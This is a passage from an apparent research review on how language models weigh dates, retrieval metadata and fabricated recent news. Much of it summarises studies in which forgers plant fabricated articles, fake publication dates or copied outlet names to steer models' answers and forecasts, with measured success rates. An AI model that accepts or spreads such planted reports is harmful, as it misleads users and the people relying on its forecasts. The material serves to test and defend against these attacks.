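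Two stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were much less affected, losing at most 2.3 points on the same 128 pages. Reasoning cut Qwen3.5's loss from 30 points to 11. When both retrieval dates were months after the day in the question, swapping them changed accuracy by at most 6 points in the five open models.

These dates were artificial, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real systems fail this way. But an ordinary question about the present meets the conditions for the large losses, because the date in the question is usually the day of retrieval. If the software fetches an old page today and takes the newer one from yesterday's cache, only the old page's retrieval date matches the date in the question. Even real retrieval dates, identical for both versions, lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 15.2 points compared with giving no retrieval dates, though the loss was clear in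 only three of the five models.

### A worked example

The example below combines these findings in one request. It extends the earlier invented request of 3 July 2026 about Claude Fable 5. The software writes each document's dates into the document's text.

```
Today is 3 July 2026. Retrieval date for all documents: 3 July 2026.

The text of document 1, published on 12 June 2026, is "Anthropic has suspended access to Claude Fable 5." It applied from 12 June to 30 June 2026 and no longer applies, as document 2 shows.

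Document 2
Published: 1 July 2026
Applies: from 1 July 2026. No end date found.
Text: Anthropic has restored access to Claude Fable 5.

As of 3 July 2026, can I use Claude Fable 5?
```

A source's publication date shows when it was written, which may not be when its content took effect. Vietnam's parliament, for example, adopted a new map of provinces on 12 June 2025, but the new provinces did not begin to operate until 1 July. An article from mid-June could describe the new map accurately and still give the wrong province for a town on that day. Web pages may also show the date of their last edit, which can be years later than the relevant sentence.

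The validity period is the most useful information in this example. Laws, drug labels and software manuals often state when they take effect or what they replace, so software can copy those dates. News articles rarely do. For news, the software can set an end date when a later article reports a change, as document 2 does for document 1, but it should write "unknown" if it has no evidence. A guessed end date could make a model discard a true report, and the re-ranking experiment shows how much harm wrong dates can do.

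The line "No longer applies" repeats what the model could work out from the dates. It is included because small models often failed to make that comparison, even when given the date a fact stopped being valid. Su and colleagues found the same problem with appointments, where the error disappeared only when the prompt stated that the event had passed.

The retrieval date appears once, for all the documents, so that it can't make one look more current than another. The claim "No end date found" holds only as of that date. If the software cached the documents on different days, it can use the cache times to decide which pages to fetch again and leave those times out of the request.

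Removing document 1 would be simpler still, and safer for this question with a weak model. But a user might ask whether the model was available on 20 June, and then document 1 is the right source. Software can instead keep the latest version published on or before the date in the question. When Oh and colleagues did this for questions about the earlier of two dates, accuracy was 15 to 31 points higher than when they showed both versions. This method works only if the software knows the two documents are versions of the same thing, and it can discard a later correction.

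The complete format is untested, so a developer should check it on the model in use. They can do this by sending only document 1, without the words "No longer applies; see document 2", first with 20 June as the date throughout the request and then with 3 July. The answer should change from "no" to a statement that the suspension has ended. If it doesn't, the model isn't using the validity period, and the software should remove expired documents before the model sees them.

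## Do dates and dated sources also make models accept fabrications?

A forger can fill in every field of that request format, including the publication date. In theory, a stated date makes models more likely to believe invented recent events as well as real ones, but no published experiment appears to have tested this by showing models genuine and fabricated post-cutoff reports with and without the date. The closest experiments keep the date constant or omit it, and vary the task, the instructions or the source. Although they can't isolate the effect of a date, they show how readily models accept fabrications when the date isn't in dispute, and which features of a report influence them.

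### Judging a report and using it

Zhang and Stadie's study of forecasting systems comes closest to testing this, since all its prompts gave the date. In their test of single passages, they told the model that each passage came from an archive of news published up to that day. They also told it to judge the content and not the dates, because dates up to today were normal. A developer who wanted a model to accept recent news might write a similar prompt.

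The models still rejected nearly half of the genuine passages, but the rate varied widely between models. The table shows the share of passages each model accepted, meaning it did not call them fabricated.

| Model | Fabricated passages accepted | Genuine passages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 8% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 32% |

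The model that accepted the most genuine passages was also the only one that accepted any fabrications. All four models had the same date and instructions, so a date line that is enough to get one model to accept real news may leave another rejecting most of it.

The models could spot fabrications better than these yes-or-no answers suggest. When Zhang and Stadie showed them five passages together and told them that exactly one was fabricated, the models picked the fabricated one 94% of the time. They may have recognised the writing style, though, because language models had written the fabrications. Zhang and Stadie expect that a forger could imitate genuine style.

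The result was very different in the forecasting task, where, with one search per question, 95% of the forecasts rested on the invented event and only 6% of the explanations questioned whether it had happened. The prompt had warned that the evidence might be unreliable and asked the model to weigh it critically, but had also told it never to refuse to give a number. Adding the fabricated article reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had pointed the opposite way, while running the system again without the article reversed 17%.

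As a control, Zhang and Stadie put a genuine article in the same position, and it changed 22% of the stock decisions, compared with 64% for a fabricated one. The gap doesn't show that models find forgeries more convincing than news, because the fabricated article reported an event invented to settle the question, while the genuine one was an article that the search had passed over. A real report of an equally decisive event might have changed the forecasts just as much, and a good forecaster should respond to such a report.

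A date therefore probably matters more when a user asks whether a report is true than when a model summarises it or forecasts from it. Acceptance is already close to its maximum when models summarise or forecast, but every prompt in the study gave the date, which may explain some of that acceptance.

A model can also use a false report without presenting it as established. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, some of them dated after its cutoff. When the ordinary model relied on one of these facts, it almost always named the prompt as the source. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents to make it state such facts as its own knowledge. This worked less well for facts dated after the cutoff, which the model kept attributing to the prompt. The experiment used small models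 and specially labeled facts, so models may attribute claims from news articles less often. An attribution such as "according to the article" lets a reader check the source, so a developer testing acceptance should count those answers separately.

### Claims the model knows nothing about

Even when a model's training data don't cover an event, the wording of a claim about it may be informative. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* tested this on GPT-4o-mini, whose training data end in October 2023. The researchers identified persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims and sorted the tactics into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, appeals to fear and conspiracy theories. They briefed the model on how common each group is and which groups tend to occur together. The full briefing added a reminder that a persuasive technique does not make a claim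 false.

They checked the model's knowledge in two stages. The first removed 12 of 20 candidate events because the model knew about them. The second looked at individual claims, since a model can know nothing about an event and still see that a claim about it is absurd. GPT-4o had written 800 false claims about the eight events. For each one, GPT-4o-mini gave a verdict and chose one of four grounds for it:

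- It had no reliable basis (398 claims).
- General knowledge was enough, for example that the World Economic Forum does not implant microchips (370).
- The claim resembled a familiar conspiracy theory (31).
- It recalled specific facts (1).

The researchers then drew 240 of the 800 claims, including 108 for which the model had no basis, and added 40 true claims about the same events from news outlets and official sources. The model rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7, answering as 50 simulated US adults. They repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the average ratings, using only the false claims for which each model reported no basis.

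| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini: true | GPT-4o-mini: false | Gemini 2.5 Flash: true | Gemini 2.5 Flash: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 3.75 | 5.26 | 4.38 |
| "Is this claim accurate?" | 3.89 | 3.65 | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Reminder only | 4.19 | 3.78 | 5.45 | 4.17 |
| Tactics only | 4.20 | 2.90 | 4.82 | 4.38 |
| Tactics and reminder | 4.69 | 3.03 | 5.40 | 3.44 |

The full briefing raised GPT-4o-mini's belief in true claims by 0.66 points and lowered its belief in false ones by 0.72. Without the reminder, the tactics made Gemini more doubtful of true claims but not of false ones. Asking GPT-4o-mini whether a claim was accurate to the best of its knowledge helped little, which is unsurprising when the model has no knowledge of the event.

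The row for the reminder alone is the most relevant to dates because that reminder, like a date or a cutoff reminder, removes a bad reason for doubting a claim. It raised both models' ratings of true claims by nearly 0.2 points without clearly raising their ratings of false ones. This is encouraging, but the reminder also asked the models to consider whether the claim was plausible, which a date line does not do.

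The measured gain from the full briefing is probably too high. GPT-4o had the briefing's catalogue of tactics when it wrote 192 of the 240 false claims, so the briefing described features that the researchers had helped to put there. The true claims were mostly plain statements, such as the FBI's crime figures. The briefed model would have far fewer clues if the false claims were written in the flat style of a news agency.

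The model may also have remembered some of the true claims. The second stage covered only false claims. At least three of the true claims describe events from 2022 or earlier, including the founding of the conservative policy programme Project 2025. Gemini's January 2025 cutoff is later than most of the events.

People gained less than the models did. Among 749 US adults, the full briefing lowered belief in false claims by 0.23 points and left belief in true ones unchanged, but the average improvement in telling true claims from false ones was not statistically significant.

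### Chatbots that can search

A chatbot with a search tool can look for a rebuttal instead of relying on wording. Two tests from August 2026 give different impressions of how well this works. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They gave popular chatbots and search engines queries based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were better than search engines at not spreading them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

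Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content, such as AI-generated images, and false claims that were circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation before and after Full Fact published articles about the claims.

The choice of falsehoods may explain the difference. Governments tend to repeat their narratives, and journalists have had time to rebut them, so a search has many rebuttals to find. A new fake image may have one rebuttal or none. Full Fact's results after publication suggest that one rebuttal isn't always enough, either because the search misses it or because the model disregards it.

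Both main findings concern false claims, so they don't show whether the same chatbots would also deny surprising true stories, as ChatGPT did with the capture of Maduro.

### Cues that a forger can copy

A publication date is the easiest cue to fake, and it can influence a model before the model judges whether a passage is true. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) describes an experiment that added invented dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them by relevance. All seven moved passages with newer dates up the ranking. When Llama 3 8B chose between two passages, adding dates reversed more than a quarter of its choices, although the passages themselves were unchanged. These rankings measure relevance, not truth, but ranking can determine which documents reach a model, so a recent date could help a fabrication get through. Ranking formulas that reward recency,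 such as the one Ahmed and colleagues tested, have the same weakness.

A test of whether models can recognise forgeries should therefore match the dates of true and false articles. *The SMeL Test* (2025) uses 413 pairs of articles on similar topics, each made up of one article from an unreliable site and a Reuters article published within five days of it. Most of the articles are from 2016 and 2017, so a test on news from after a model's training cutoff would need new ones.

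The name of an outlet is just as easy to copy, and studies disagree about how much it matters. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables with conflicting details about invented people, buildings and events, and attributed each table to an invented source. Eleven models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

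Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found no such effect. They added five fabricated articles per question to the news that a forecasting system searched. Its forecast probability moved about 21 percentage points towards the articles' claim, whether the articles were labelled as coming from major news agencies, obscure sites or the most frequent publishers in the collection.

Both studies used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, so the task probably explains the disagreement. Schuster and colleagues' models had to choose between two equally plausible claims that differed almost only in their source. Lu and Zhang's system condensed the articles into bullet points before forecasting, and the publisher's name may have been lost in the process. Credible names also seem to matter little in fine-tuning. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), models trained on false documents came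 to believe them about as strongly whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none.

Models can also treat repetition as confirmation. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse a model's preference. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, one fabricated article moved 56% of eligible forecasts across the 50% line, and ten moved 89%. Part of this effect comes from adding any relevant text, since five balanced articles moved 30% of eligible forecasts upwards.

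A conflicting second source helps only partly. When Zhang and Stadie gave a model two fabricated articles with opposite implications, its forecast followed the first article's direction 44% of the time, compared with 86% when that article was alone. Of the 614 explanations, 83% mentioned the conflict, but none expressed uncertainty about the direction. Adding a genuine second article to the fabricated one made no difference.

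A forger can also choose a claim that sounds ordinary. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, ClashEval, in which models gave up their own correct answer for an incorrect retrieved one more than 60% of the time, but did so less often when the incorrect answer was less plausible. Plausibility probably matters even more for post-cutoff events, because the model has no correct answer of its own. It may therefore accept an ordinary-sounding fabrication but reject a surprising true report. Giving the model the current date can't fix this, because the true report is still surprising once the model knows that it isn't from the future.

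### Cues that software can check

Checking a cue is useful when the forger doesn't control the result. One of Zhang and Stadie's fabricated articles, dated 26 June 2026, reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had fined Disney $2.5 billion. After the article entered the archive, one forecasting system changed its average prediction for Disney's shares from a 1.4% rise to a 2.4% fall. The table shows what five checks would reveal about such an article if its author had published it on the web.

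| Check | What it would show | Does it expose the forgery? |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | The article says the shares fell on Friday, and 26 June 2026 was a Friday | No |
| Date when software first saw the page | 26 June or soon after | No, but it would expose a backdated article |
| Publisher's own page | The article is there, on the forger's site | Only if the software treats unknown sites with caution |
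| Independent reports | No other outlet mentions the fine | Yes, once other outlets have had time to report it |
| Organisation concerned | The FTC has announced no such fine | Yes |

The calendar check takes almost no effort, but careful forgeries will pass it. Zhang and Stadie told the models writing their articles to name only current office-holders and not to describe later events as past. Among the articles for 308 prediction-market questions, they later found three that named an outdated office-holder. The check is more useful against careless forgeries and old hoaxes with new dates.

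A page's declared date is unreliable. Lu and Zhang used a collection of 17.4 million news articles whose declared dates ran from 1995 to 2029. They relied instead on the time when the crawler, the program that collects pages, fetched each article. Software can use this time for checks without showing it to the model.

Software should also take the outlet's name from the web address it fetched, not from a label in the text. Lu and Zhang found that accepting articles only from the 2,000 most frequent publishers blocked fabricated articles from unknown sites and did not make ordinary forecasts less accurate. But the filter relied on the label, so it failed when the fabricated articles carried the names of accepted publishers.

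Genuine outlets can carry forgeries. Zhang and Stadie cite a fake press release about Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin, which went out through GlobeNewswire, a genuine press-release service, in September 2021. Litecoin rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story. In 2015, someone filed a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon in the US financial regulator's own database, and Avon's shares rose 20%. Readers could have caught both forgeries by checking with the companies, but not by checking that the outlet was genuine.

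Independent reports are the most general check, but software has to count origins rather than articles, because ten sites that reprint one press release are one source. The age of the story also matters, since a lack of other coverage is weak evidence of fabrication an hour after an event but strong evidence a week later. This is Goldberg's condition about time again. Dates could help a model tell real reports from fabricated ones here, because a model that knows today's date and the article's date can judge whether other outlets have had time to report the event.

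However, a system can flag that a story has a single source without changing its forecast. One of the forecasting systems that Zhang and Stadie rebuilt has a supervisor, a final model call that reviews ten separate forecasts. In 29% of the runs with a fabricated article, the supervisor's explanation mentioned that the event came from a single report or was missing from other coverage. The supervisor replaced the average forecast in only 10 of 300 runs, because the system allowed this only when the supervisor was highly confident.

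Zhang and Stadie suggest a fixed rule that gives less weight to events with a single source. They have not tested it, and it would also give less weight to genuine exclusives until other outlets reported them.

A prompt that asks a model to check a claim should ask separately whether the claim is true and when it became public. A fact-checking prompt in *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, tells a model to search for the specific details of a claim and return "false" if any of them is wrong. If the claim is true, the model also returns the date when its latest detail became public, even if that is later than the reference date. The date then doesn't count for or against the claim, however recent or surprising it is.

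### Treating search results as ground truth

Some prompts try to keep models from rejecting recent news by telling them to treat search results as ground truth. Google Cloud's sample instruction similarly makes the supplied text the only source of truth. Ahmed and colleagues found that telling models to follow documents roughly doubled the damage from outdated ones.

The evidence on fabrications also counts against this advice. Models that forecast from news already rely on most decisive articles, even when the prompt asks them to be critical, so the instruction would help little with forecasting. When a user asks whether a story is true, the instruction would lead models to accept genuine reports that they now reject, but also every forgery that the search returns.

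A general warning may not help much either. One of Lu and Zhang's forecasters was prompted to discount speculative coverage and had a stricter filter that kept only the most relevant articles. Five fabricated articles moved 77% of its eligible forecasts across the 50% line, compared with 74% for the ordinary version. The filter had removed more genuine articles than fabricated ones, because the fabricated ones were written to be relevant. The study didn't test the warning without the filter.

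A better prompt would treat the date and the documents differently. The date comes from a clock, so the developer can vouch for it, but nobody has vouched for the pages that a search returns. For example:

"Today's date is correct. Search results are reports and may be false, however recent they are. Name the source of each recent claim, and say so if you found only one independent source."

This wording is untested. It gives the model no reason to reject a report for being recent, and it tells the model to attribute claims, which Sutradhar and Roger's small model did without instruction. A developer can compare it with a ground-truth instruction on the same genuine and fabricated reports. The wording is too cautious if it makes the model hedge about true stories that many independent outlets have confirmed.
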